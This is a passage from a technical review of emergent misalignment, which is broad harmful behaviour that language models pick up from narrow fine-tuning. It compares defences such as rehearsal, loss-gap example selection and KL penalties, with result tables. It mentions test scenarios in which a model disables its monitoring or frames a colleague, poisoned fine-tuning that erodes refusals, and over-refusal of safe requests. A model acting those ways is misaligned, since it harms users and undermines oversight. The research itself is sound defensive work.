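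Alignment training still seems to protect somewhat against misalignment from fine-tuning. In the web-application test, pretrained models gave misaligned answers more often after fine-tuning than instruction-tuned models did. Betley and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found stronger misalignment in models trained only to be helpful than in safety-trained ones.

### Why broad harmfulness may be easier to learn

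A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be harmful only about medicine, or harmful in general. Both would fit the data, because every training prompt is about medicine. To be harmful only about medicine, the model also seems to need a way to tell medical questions from others and to behave differently on each.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they added a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions without misalignment, according to the team's research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They used LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and steering vectors, which are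 single vectors added to a model's activations. A model can therefore learn the narrow solution, but it needs an added training constraint to do so.

They then compared the solutions on two properties:

- *Efficiency* is how low a loss the solution reaches on the training data for a change of a given size. The size is the norm, or length, of the learned change. Adjusting for it matters because a solution could otherwise win simply by being a larger change.
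- *Stability* is how well the solution keeps working when the researchers push it slightly in other directions. Training is noisy, so a solution that tolerates small errors should be easier to find and to stay near.

The general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the medical data, even after the adjustment for norm, and was more robust to perturbation.

Part of the gap in loss could come from the KL penalty, since an extra constraint usually makes a model fit the training data less well. Soligo and colleagues therefore removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model on the same data. The model reverted to the general solution. Kaczér and colleagues, summarizing this work, call the KL defense fragile because minimal training without it brought back the broad misalignment.

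Further training could also cause further forgetting, so the reversion alone does not distinguish between the two explanations. The lower loss is stronger evidence that this is not ordinary forgetting, in which damage to old behavior is a side effect that doesn't help with the new task. Here, the broad change helps the model fit the medical data, so training reinforces it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to move training away from its current solution. No run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. On the larger question sets, the differences were at most about 5 points out of 100. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but its result is consistent with the finding that training must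 be steered specifically toward the narrow solution.

It is less clear why general harmfulness fits medical data so well. Soligo and colleagues report that the general solution also influences the model's predictions for pretraining text more strongly, which suggests that the model learned something like a general concept of harmfulness before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then only need to strengthen that concept instead of building a new rule for medicine. How the concept forms in pretraining remains an open question.

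### Shared directions and their limits

A ready-made concept of this kind should be detectable inside the model, and several groups have found evidence of one, which Betley and colleagues summarize. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature that grows stronger during training on insecure code and then becomes active on unrelated prompts. Chen and colleagues changed the amount of emergent misalignment by adding or subtracting "persona vectors". Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction of general misalignment, and that removing it reduces the misbehavior.

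These findings fit the easier-solution explanation well, but forgetting could produce them too. If post-training taught the model to suppress a harmful direction that pretraining had created, then strengthening that direction and weakening its suppression would look much the same in the activations. Giordani's shared alignment direction and the persona directions might be two descriptions of one mechanism.

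The direction also seems less universal than early results suggested. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between directions from models trained on different data, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%. A protection based on one known harmful direction could therefore fail on a new kind of data, or even increase misalignment.

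Li and colleagues think a prompt's closeness to the training data is the important factor. For 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they measured how far the model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The original models showed almost no such relation (−0.07). The strong correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, in the best-performing layer, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

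The format of the data also mattered. When the researchers rewrote advice as code-completion tasks without changing its content, misalignment fell sharply. Across all their rewritten datasets, the average drop was 52.5%. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with a similar structure.

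Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. Harmfulness was consistently related to distance in the fine-tuned models, but not in models that were only instructed to be evil. This counts against a complete switch of character, but it doesn't rule out persona features, because a persona might be more active on some prompts than on others.

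### What each explanation predicts

Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations of emergent misalignment rest on different data, models and training setups, which makes them hard to test against each other. But some of the explanations' predictions clearly differ.

| Question | If the model forgets | If broad harm is easier to learn | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harmless data from the same domain cause misalignment? | Yes, to some extent | Little or none | Some for code, almost none for advice |
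| Does insecure code misalign a pretrained model more than secure code does? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the fine-tuned model answer like the pretrained one? | Yes | Not necessarily | Only weakly |
| Does the broad change help the model fit the target data? | No | Yes | Yes |

Speed of recovery looks like another useful test of forgetting, but the evidence is shaky. If a few good examples restore alignment, the fine-tune probably suppressed it rather than erased it. Rao and colleagues at first saw almost immediate recovery, but this depended largely on differences in response length between the datasets. Once they evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

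For someone choosing a protection, the main difference is what preservation data they need. If alignment depends on one shared mechanism that fine-tuning weakens by accident, a modest sample of the old behavior from almost any subject should keep the mechanism working across all subjects, because nothing in the target data rewards its loss.

If the target data rewards broad harmfulness, preservation examples penalize the broad solution only on prompts like those examples. The model will tend toward the next easiest solution that fits both the target data and the preservation examples. That might be "harmful only about medicine", which the developer wants, but it could also be "harmful except in ordinary chat". The preservation data, or the prompts on which a penalty applies, would have to cover the contexts where the behavior would otherwise spread. If Li and colleagues are right about distance,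 prompts close to the training data need the most coverage.

Good results on everyday questions can't distinguish these cases. Selected rehearsal did well on such questions after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but its preservation data was ordinary chat, and the test was more or less the same. A better experiment would keep the preservation data fixed and test on prompts increasingly unlike it, including some that resemble the target data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found models that misbehave only on prompts that resemble the target data, as we would expect from the easier-solution explanation.

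Both explanations can be true. Alignment training may make the broad solution harder to reach, while harmful data pushes the model toward it. Fine-tuning that erodes the effects of alignment training would then make the harmful data more effective. Betley and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested their models every 10 steps and found that both secure and insecure code quickly changed the probabilities of misaligned answers. After about 40 steps, the probabilities kept rising with insecure code but leveled off or fell with secure code. The early change could be forgetting, but the later divergence depends on the content of the data.

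Which of the two explanations matters more probably depends on the failure. For refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning, forgetting is more plausible, because training on correct math solutions doesn't favor complying with harmful requests. Adding a small set of refusals to the training data might then be enough to preserve the behavior. For emergent misalignment, the easier-solution explanation has better support. Continual learning methods can still help, since a penalty or a preservation example can block the broad solution regardless of why training favors it. But the protection has to cover more kinds of prompts and stay in place for as long as training on the harmful data continues.

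## Rehearsal: mixing in examples of the behavior to keep

Rehearsal changes the training data but not the algorithm. The provider adds ordinary requests, paired with good answers, to the customer's examples and trains the model on both. A model that became broadly harmful would still fit the customer's bad medical advice, but it would assign lower probability to the good answers, so training favors such a model less.

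Rehearsal has removed most emergent misalignment on everyday questions, with little loss of the target behavior. It was inadequate in one smaller set of experiments, and the likely reasons help show which examples a provider should mix in.

### The procedure and its main choices

A rehearsal run has four steps:

1. Choose the preservation data, which consist of prompts paired with the kind of answer the model should keep giving. Kaczér and colleagues took theirs from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic public collection of user requests with answers.
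2. Set the ratio of preservation data to target data. With 5,400 target examples, a ratio of 5% means adding 270.
3. Interleave the two, spreading the preservation examples evenly through the target data in the same chat format.
4. Train as usual.

The loss has one term for the target data $T$ and one for the preservation data $A$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(A)$$

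In plain mixing, every example has the same weight, so the only way to give the preservation data more influence is to add more examples. Up-weighting raises $\lambda$ instead, which gives a small set more influence.

A higher ratio gives more protection but has greater drawbacks. With random examples from WildGuardMix, a ratio of 1% (only 54 examples) cut the 7-billion-parameter model's general misalignment by a third to a half on the three advice datasets, and a ratio of 5% cut it by 78% to 95%. The 32-billion-parameter model needed a higher ratio, since 1% cut its misalignment by only about a quarter to a third on the same datasets.

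A provider must also decide where the answers come from. The answers in WildGuardMix come from other models, so training on them may teach a different style along with good behavior. Kaczér and colleagues therefore also tried having the original model answer the same prompts. Its answers are already probable under that model, so training on them should change little apart from counteracting the target data.

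When the benign examples are added also matters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred benign examples could restore alignment after a harmful fine-tune. But the model stays misaligned until someone does this repair, and because the repair uses no target data, the model could lose some of what the customer wanted. Rehearsal instead keeps both kinds of data in training throughout.

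### Selecting examples by the gap in loss

Kaczér and colleagues look for the preservation examples that a broadly misaligned model would fit worst, rather than sampling at random as if all examples were equally useful. They adapt a method that Moore and Lewis proposed in 2010 for choosing language-model training text.

They first fine-tune several copies of the model on known harmful datasets, deliberately making them misaligned. None of the copies sees the customer's data. To protect against insecure code, for example, they use models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice. They then compute the average loss per token of each candidate answer:

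$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(d) = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $d$ is a candidate whose answer has $n$ tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token number $k$, given the prompt and the answer so far. If $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{mis}$ is the average of this loss over the misaligned models and $\mathcal{L}_{al}$ is the loss under the aligned model, the candidate's score is

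$$s_d = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{mis}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{al}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{al}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose a user asks how to make up with a friend after missing her wedding, and the answer is kind and sensible. The aligned model's loss on that answer is 0.80 per token, and three misaligned models have losses of 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30, which average 1.20. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 for illustration, the score is (1.20 − 0.80)/(0.80 + 0.1), or about 0.44. A candidate on which the aligned and misaligned models had equal losses would score zero and be of little use, since a misaligned model could fit it just as well.

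The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps very easy answers from dominating the ranking. If a one-word answer had a loss of 0.02 under the aligned model and 0.06 under the misaligned ones, the score without $\varepsilon$ would be 2.0, even though the losses differ by only 0.04. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the score would be 0.33.

The highest-scoring candidates become the preservation data, after one more filter. Misaligned models are often bad at refusing, so refusals have large loss gaps and rank near the top. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so they drop any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words. This filter is crude, and would discard the advice about the wedding if it opened with "Call her and apologize". Kaczér and colleagues suggest using a language model for this step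 in future.

The filter also mattered for misalignment. At a ratio of 5%, selection without the filter was no better than random sampling on the 7B model, averaged over the four datasets. On the 32B model it was much worse, with an average general misalignment rate of 11.3%, compared with 5.2% for random examples and 4.5% for selection with the filter. So a large loss gap alone is a poor basis for choosing examples. Refusals may distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones very well but teach a model little about how to answer a bored user.

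### Results on code, legal and security data

The table gives general misalignment rates in percent for both model sizes. "Selected" means selection with the refusal filter. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Preservation data | 7B code | 7B legal | 7B security | 32B code | 32B legal | 32B security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 26.25 | 4.18 | 40.83 | 40.83 |
| Random, 5% | 0.58 | 2.33 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 3.21 | 5.26 |
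| Selected, 5% | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.33 | 4.01 | 5.68 |
| Self-generated, 5% | 0.79 | 2.54 | 1.63 | 0.00 | 3.75 | 5.33 |
| Random, 50% | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| Selected, 50% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Self-generated, 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.38 |

Every version of rehearsal removed most of the misalignment, and the choice among them mattered much less than using rehearsal at all. Selecting examples helped on the 7B model at a 5% rehearsal ratio, most clearly with legal data. On the 32B model at the same ratio, selection did slightly worse than random sampling on legal and security data, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Misalignment from bad medical advice was harder to reduce in the larger model. At 5%, it fell from 35.42% to 11.33% with random examples and 7.89% with selected ones. Both rates came close to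 1% or below only at a ratio of 50%.

Rehearsal mostly preserved the target behavior. With 5% selected examples, the 7B model's in-domain rate was 52.80% for code, 21.73% for legal advice and 18.23% for security advice, all within about 1.5 percentage points of the unprotected model's rates. The 32B model lost a little more, keeping about 87% of its in-domain rate on legal and security data.

The versions differ most in coherence. Averaged over the four datasets, 18% of the unprotected 7B model's answers to general questions were incoherent. Random rehearsal at 5% left that share unchanged, but at 50% it raised it to 26%. Selected and self-generated examples lowered it to about 13% at either ratio. On the 32B model, selected examples brought no such benefit, but self-generated examples at 50% reduced the share of incoherent general answers from 7.7% to 0.04%.

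Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected examples give the best overall result. That is fair for the 7B runs, but for the larger model, self-generated answers look at least as good. Their effect on misalignment was almost the same, their effect on coherence was far better, and producing them doesn't require training misaligned models. The obvious next step would be to combine the two methods by having the reference model rewrite the selected examples.

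A later replication makes it unlikely that these are lucky single runs. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, retrained the 7B model on the three advice datasets with three random seeds each. They added 20% randomly chosen WildGuardMix examples, without refusals, and used a different judge. Between 34% and 38% of the unprotected models' coherent answers were misaligned. Rehearsal reduced this to 1.9% for security, 2.9% for legal and 5.6% for medical advice, and the in-domain rates hardly moved. (Much more misalignment came back when the prompt resembled the training data, a problem that a later section takes up.)

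### Ordinary learning and the cost of rehearsal

Rehearsal did not noticeably interfere with harmless tasks. On the first tier of OpSwap with swapped operators, plain fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy, random rehearsal 28.5% and selected rehearsal 36.1%. On the Faroese questions, the same three methods scored 41.6%, 40.9% and 40.3%. Mai and Kaczér repeated both kinds of task with three seeds and added contract clause classification. The only drop with random rehearsal was 0.6 points on the hardest tier of OpSwap, which is within the noise.

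The method's design would lead us to expect this, because ordinary chat examples don't show what a plus sign should mean in an algebra exercise and so don't compete with the new rule. If the preservation data included standard arithmetic, it would compete with that rule.

In reinforcement learning, the target data have no written answers to mix with rehearsal examples, so Kaczér and colleagues alternated batches of reinforcement learning on grade-school math with batches of supervised training on WildGuardMix. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 90.7% without rehearsal, 91.3% with 5% rehearsal and 93.7% with 20%. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so the safest conclusion is that rehearsal did not reduce accuracy. The math data caused no misalignment even without rehearsal, so the experiment does not show whether rehearsal would prevent misalignment that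 arises from reinforcement learning.

Adding 5% more examples takes about 5% more training, and adding 50% takes about 50% more, which a provider would notice on every job. Selecting the examples also takes compute, but only once. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with three misaligned 7B models and one aligned one takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, while 100 fine-tunes of 6,000 examples each take about 80. Their estimate leaves out training the three misaligned models, which would add another 2.4 GPU-hours at the same 0.8 per fine-tune. Selection would then take roughly 4% as much compute as the 100 jobs, and that share would shrink as the provider reused the selected set for more jobs.

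### An experiment in which mixing was not enough

Rehearsal worked much less well in the selective-generalization experiments. Mixing the 300 or so preservation examples into the bad medical advice did not prevent misalignment. The model learned to do well on the preservation data without staying aligned on other questions. Raising $\lambda$ far enough to prevent the misalignment reduced performance on the target task.

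Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, because Kaczér and colleagues got good results on the same kind of data with 270. The two studies differ in other ways that could matter:

- The preservation data were narrower and worse. The set had only 221 distinct examples. It was also a preference dataset, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and the researchers later noted that some of the "better" answers were not especially aligned in themselves.
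- Another source had written the answers. Mixing then teaches the model the habits of that dataset along with good behavior.
- The model may have overfitted to the sample, learning to behave well on prompts like those 300 and badly elsewhere.
- The bar for an aligned answer was higher, so even a mildly dismissive answer could count against the method.

Plain mixing worked better when the researchers replaced the preservation data with a larger, more varied set of safety examples, which directly supports the first explanation.

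Who wrote the answers seems to matter less, at least for misalignment. The researchers suspected that it mattered and wanted to repeat the experiment with answers from the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues have since made that comparison on their own data. At a ratio of 5%, self-generated answers were no better against misalignment than random examples with the original answers. The two were roughly equal on all four datasets at 7B and on three of four at 32B. The self-generated answers did improve coherence. Rewriting might still help a dataset with odd or mediocre answers, but the gain would then come from the quality of the new answers.

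Overfitting is harder to separate from narrow data, since a narrow sample is what makes overfitting harmful. A result from Mai and Kaczér suggests that the number of distinct examples isn't always decisive. They replaced half of their 1,080 preservation examples with second copies of the other half and saw no clear change in misalignment on prompts that resembled the target data. But 540 varied requests may already be enough to get the full benefit of this kind of data, and the result may not hold for a few hundred lower-quality examples.

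In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, corrections about capital cities mostly failed to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics. Only preservation examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic. These results varied a lot between runs, but the researchers also found elsewhere that preservation data protected better when they were closer in meaning to the prompts at risk.

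### Coverage in a task with colors and trigger words

The same researchers built a toy task to study coverage without having to judge alignment. A model receives a trigger word or phrase and a point on a plane, with both coordinates between −3 and 3. It has to answer orange, blue or green. The triggers fall into seven categories, such as positive emotions, with 15 triggers in each.

They first trained Gemma 2, a small 2-billion-parameter model, until it gave the right color every time, including for combinations of points and triggers it had not seen. This model represents the aligned reference model. They then fine-tuned it only on triggers from the positive-emotions category, with the colors reversed so that points in the upper half of the plane were blue and those in the lower half were orange. All other categories were supposed to keep their old colors.

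The model learned the new colors for positive emotions, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. This suggests that it applied the new rule everywhere, since a model that had lost the old rule and was guessing would still be right some of the time. The researchers describe the result as catastrophic forgetting, but it seems closer to the broad solution from the previous section, because "reverse the colors" is a simpler rule than "reverse the colors for positive emotions".

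Rehearsal with examples of a single trigger from one other category restored the right colors for that trigger but hardly at all for the rest, so the model had in effect learned an exception. Adding examples of five triggers from the same category, with 20 data points for each, raised accuracy on the other triggers in that category and, to some extent, in categories with no added examples.

So whether rehearsal protects prompts it does not contain depends on how varied it is. With one trigger, the model can fit the data most easily by memorizing the exception. As the number of triggers grows, memorizing them becomes harder relative to learning a rule about which category the reversal applies to. A similar threshold might explain the difference between the two studies of medical advice. A few hundred requests on many subjects could make "bad advice only about medicine" the easiest rule to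 learn, while a few hundred from a narrow set might only teach the model to behave well on requests of that kind.

The analogy is limited because a chat model's prompts have no clear boundaries like those between the toy task's seven categories. A language model also has knowledge of good and bad conduct from pretraining, which has no counterpart in the toy task. That knowledge could make alignment spread from a few examples more easily than an arbitrary color rule does.

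### Why studies of interleaving disagree

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, examines this disagreement through experiments on the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. It finds that no single property of the preservation data explains the disagreement. Much of the gap comes from the evaluation. The standard questions are very short (one is "hey I feel bored"), and making the prompts longer substantially changed the measured misalignment at both model sizes.

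This makes the low rates in the table a less certain guide to real use. Customers often write long prompts, with background, pasted documents and several requests at once. A protection tuned on one-line questions might do better or worse on these, and a provider can find out only by testing longer prompts too. For the same reason, two groups could evaluate the same protected model and disagree about whether the protection worked.

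The workshop paper also identifies a region of the model's internal activations that can be used to predict whether a given set of preservation data will work. Rewriting benign data to fall within this region considerably reduced emergent misalignment in both models. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that misbehavior depends on how close a prompt's activations are to those of the training data. If misalignment spreads through nearby activations, preservation data should work best where it would otherwise spread. The rewriting result is also evidence that a benign dataset that fails in one form can work in another, so a failure with one dataset doesn't show that rehearsal itself is ineffective.

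The subject of the preservation data matters as well. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, a dataset that causes emergent misalignment although none of it is harmful. They mixed in either self-reports, in which the model answers questions about itself, or ordinary instructions with good answers. This preservation data made up between 1% and 33% of the mix. Self-reports reduced misalignment more, on average, across four tests: the usual eight questions, a test of truthfulness, and two scenarios in which the model could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague.

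Tagade and colleagues think that emergent misalignment disrupts the model's sense of its own character and that self-reports stabilize it. Their result is compatible with that, but self-reports might also work better for a simpler reason. For example, they might be closer in activation space to opinions about art than typical instructions are. The comparison covers one model and one dataset. At the highest ratio, where a third of the mix is preservation data, training takes 50% more examples than training on the target data alone.

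For a provider choosing preservation data, the most defensible starting point is a broad set of everyday requests, excluding refusals, with answers from the reference model. Examples close to the target may add protection, but they are risky to choose without checking whether they conflict with it. For example, good medical answers would directly contradict a target of bad medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues also note that their general-purpose data reduced misalignment more than in-domain data did in a study by Wang and colleagues, but this is only weak evidence because the two studies used different models.

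### Rehearsing refusals

Dropping refusals from the preservation data makes sense when the aim is to keep everyday answers aligned, but a provider that wants to preserve the refusals themselves has to include them. Alssum and colleagues tested two methods that include them, each with safety examples amounting to 5% of the user's data.

SafeInstr (Bianchi et al., 2024) is plain rehearsal with safety data. Alssum and colleagues tested it in the poisoned condition, which for the math and movie-review tasks meant 500 harmful examples and 250 safety examples. SafeInstr still reduced the attack success rate by about 92% on each task, from 76.7% to 5.8% after training on math, from 78.3% to 6.4% on movie reviews, and from 86.9% to 7.2% on programming. Performance on the user's task fell by at most one point.

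Refresh Learning adds a step to rehearsal that is meant to keep the model from memorizing the stored examples. For every batch, it first moves the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma F^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the step and $F$ estimates how much each weight matters to the safety training. Dividing by $F$ moves the important weights less, so the model mostly unlearns details that safety does not depend on. The method then takes an ordinary training step on the same batch.

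With clean user data, Refresh Learning had the lowest attack success rates of the six methods compared. It reduced the rate from 66.0% to 0.2% for math, from 46.4% to zero for programming, and from 6.2% to 0.2% for movie reviews. But it also reduced accuracy on movie reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%, a large drop for preventing a fairly small loss of refusals. The share of math problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%, and there was almost no loss on programming.

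Alssum and colleagues did not test SafeInstr on clean data or Refresh Learning on poisoned data, so it is unclear whether the unlearning step improves on plain rehearsal. Either way, a few hundred refusals preserved most of what fine-tuning would otherwise have eroded. The forgetting explanation predicts this result for refusals, but the stored examples came from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse, which made the task easier.

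Rehearsing refusals can make a model refuse safe requests too. Alssum and colleagues did not measure this for SafeInstr or Refresh Learning, but models trained with two related methods that also use stored safety data refused between 8.5% and 23.5% of safe requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues had found earlier that adding safety data equal to at most 5% of the task data was enough to preserve safe behavior, and that adding more could cause exaggerated refusals. A natural remedy is to pair the refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, as the original safety training did for the same purpose.

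A provider with no suitable preservation data could instead leave out the target examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, rank training examples by the size of their gradients, which are large when the desired answer differs a lot from what the model would have written. In harmless data, the examples with large gradients are often questions with very short answers, where the model would have given a long one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, chosen in three ways. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random choice, and to 5.8% with gradients close to the median. The three methods ranked in the same order on Llama-3.1-8B.

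In further tests on three models, choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead preserved refusals even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The approach suits harmless data in which a minority of examples causes most of the erosion. It would do little for a dataset made up entirely of bad medical advice, because the examples closest to the median would be bad advice too.

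## Penalties for changing the model's outputs or activations

An output penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's predictions on some text diverge from those of a reference model. Researchers still have to choose the text, but they don't have to collect good answers for the model to reproduce, as they do for rehearsal, because the reference model's predictions serve as the standard.

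A penalty computed on the target data opposes the change the customer wants. Computing it on preservation data mostly avoids this conflict, but protects behavior only on the kinds of prompts those data cover. The same choice of data arises for methods that compare internal activations instead of outputs.

### A KL penalty on the target data

Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL penalty on the target data, so they need no preservation data at all. The loss is

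$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the reference model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried five strengths on the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell in the table gives the general misalignment rate and then the in-domain rate, in percent, from a single run.

| λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
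| 0 (unprotected) | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

They chose a strength of 0.1 for their main comparison because it removed about 90% of the misalignment and kept some of the target behavior. The model retained about half of its in-domain rate on code and about 40% on legal and security advice. Counting only coherent answers, as in the earlier medical example, lowers these figures to 45% for code, 29% for legal advice and 23% for security advice.

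Code is the exception in this table. At a strength of 0.03, the penalty removed 87% of the general misalignment from insecure code and kept 97% of the in-domain rate, a much better trade-off than at the chosen setting. On the advice datasets, the same strength removed only 27% to 48% of the general misalignment. One possible reason is that even secure code caused some misalignment. A weak penalty might be enough to stop drift that the target doesn't require, but training on bad advice rewards broad harmfulness, which might take a stronger penalty to prevent. No single strength suited all four datasets, and a provider has to set it before knowing how the customer's data will affect the model.

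Even the weakest penalty, 0.01, reduced the share of incoherent answers to general questions from 19.0% to 1.4% after training on code, and by about half or more after training on the other datasets.

The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern at a strength of 0.1. Its general misalignment rate fell to zero for code, 2.5% for medical advice, 2.9% for security advice and 5.8% for legal advice, and none of its general answers were incoherent. But it kept only 59% of its in-domain rate on medical advice, 41% on code and a quarter on security and legal advice.

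The penalty also reduces the side effects of fine-tuning on harmless data. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on math and programming and tracked 112 scores for traits such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. Without a penalty, the scores changed by 4.68 percentage points on average. A penalty strength of 0.05 reduced this only to 4.26 points, while 0.5 reduced it to 2.29. The number of scores that clearly shifted by more than 5 points fell from 32 to 13.

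Some of that drift was an improvement. In a broader comparison of four models, Elcock and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning improved 28 of 60 alignment measures and worsened 30. A KL penalty resists both kinds of change because it pulls the model back toward the reference model, including its faults.

### How much an unlikely answer can gain

A small example shows how the two terms of the loss balance. Suppose the target data call for an answer that the reference model gives with probability $p_0 = 0.001$, and treat every other answer as a single alternative. If the fine-tuned model gives the wanted answer with probability $p$, the loss is

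$$-\ln p + \lambda\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The first term falls as $p$ rises, and the penalty grows as $p$ moves away from 0.001. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{1}{\lambda p}$$

The left side is how far the log-odds of the wanted answer have moved. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $p$ is about 0.97 and both sides equal about 10.3. At $\lambda = 0.3$, $p$ is about 0.49, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is about 0.18, where both sides equal about 5.4. So a penalty of 0.1 barely limits how often the model gives the wanted answer, while with a penalty of 1 the model usually doesn't give it.

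The result depends somewhat on the order of the two models in the divergence. With the reference model first, the solution is $p = (1 + \lambda p_0)/(1 + \lambda)$, which gives 0.91 at a penalty strength of 0.1 and 0.50 at a strength of 1. Compared with the other order, this restrains the model slightly more when the penalty is weak and much less when it is strong.

### Why the model failed to learn swapped operators

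The real model did much worse than the example suggests. Kaczér and colleagues trained it on OpSwap, the arithmetic task with swapped operators, with a penalty strength of 0.1. It scored 0% on tier 1, where plus and times trade places, and 1% and 0% on the two harder tiers. Without the penalty, it scored 30%, 34% and 38%. The penalized model's scores were exactly the same as before training. But its score on ordinary arithmetic rose from 41% to 48%, compared with 37% after plain fine-tuning, so the penalty had not stopped all learning.

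The optimum in the example, 0.97, therefore doesn't explain the failure. At least three things might.

First, the wanted answer may start out much less likely than 0.001. A chat model gives nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 plus 2. If it gave 8 a probability of one in a million, the optimum at a penalty strength of 0.1 would raise that to 0.69. An answer that needs four such steps in a row would then come out right 22% of the time, a clear loss but still well above zero.

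Second, the penalty may be stronger than its coefficient suggests. The formula doesn't specify whether the divergence is summed or averaged over the tokens of an answer. If the code averages the cross-entropy but sums the divergence, a strength of 0.1 on a 50-token answer works like a strength of 5. The optimum would then be about 0.05, and getting several steps right in a row would be nearly impossible. But medical answers are usually longer than a line of arithmetic, so the penalty should have affected them more, and the model still learned to give a good deal of bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, the model probably gave that advice a much higher probability than it gave the arithmetic, which could explain part of the difference.

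Third, the optimum describes where training would end if it ran long enough and could set each probability freely. In practice the model has to discover a rule. Until it does, it can't predict the right number and can at most lower the probability of the usual one. This reduces the cross-entropy somewhat, but the penalty discourages it. Even in the two-outcome example, a penalty of 0.1 cancels about 35% of the push toward the wanted answer when $p$ reaches 0.5, and 82% at 0.9. Plain fine-tuning got only 30% of the tier-1 answers right, so even without a penalty, training was far from finished. A slower run could easily have ended before the model learned the new rule.

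The third explanation seems to fit best with scores that did not change at all, but it is a guess. Training for longer, or repeating the training at a strength of 0.01, would help test it.

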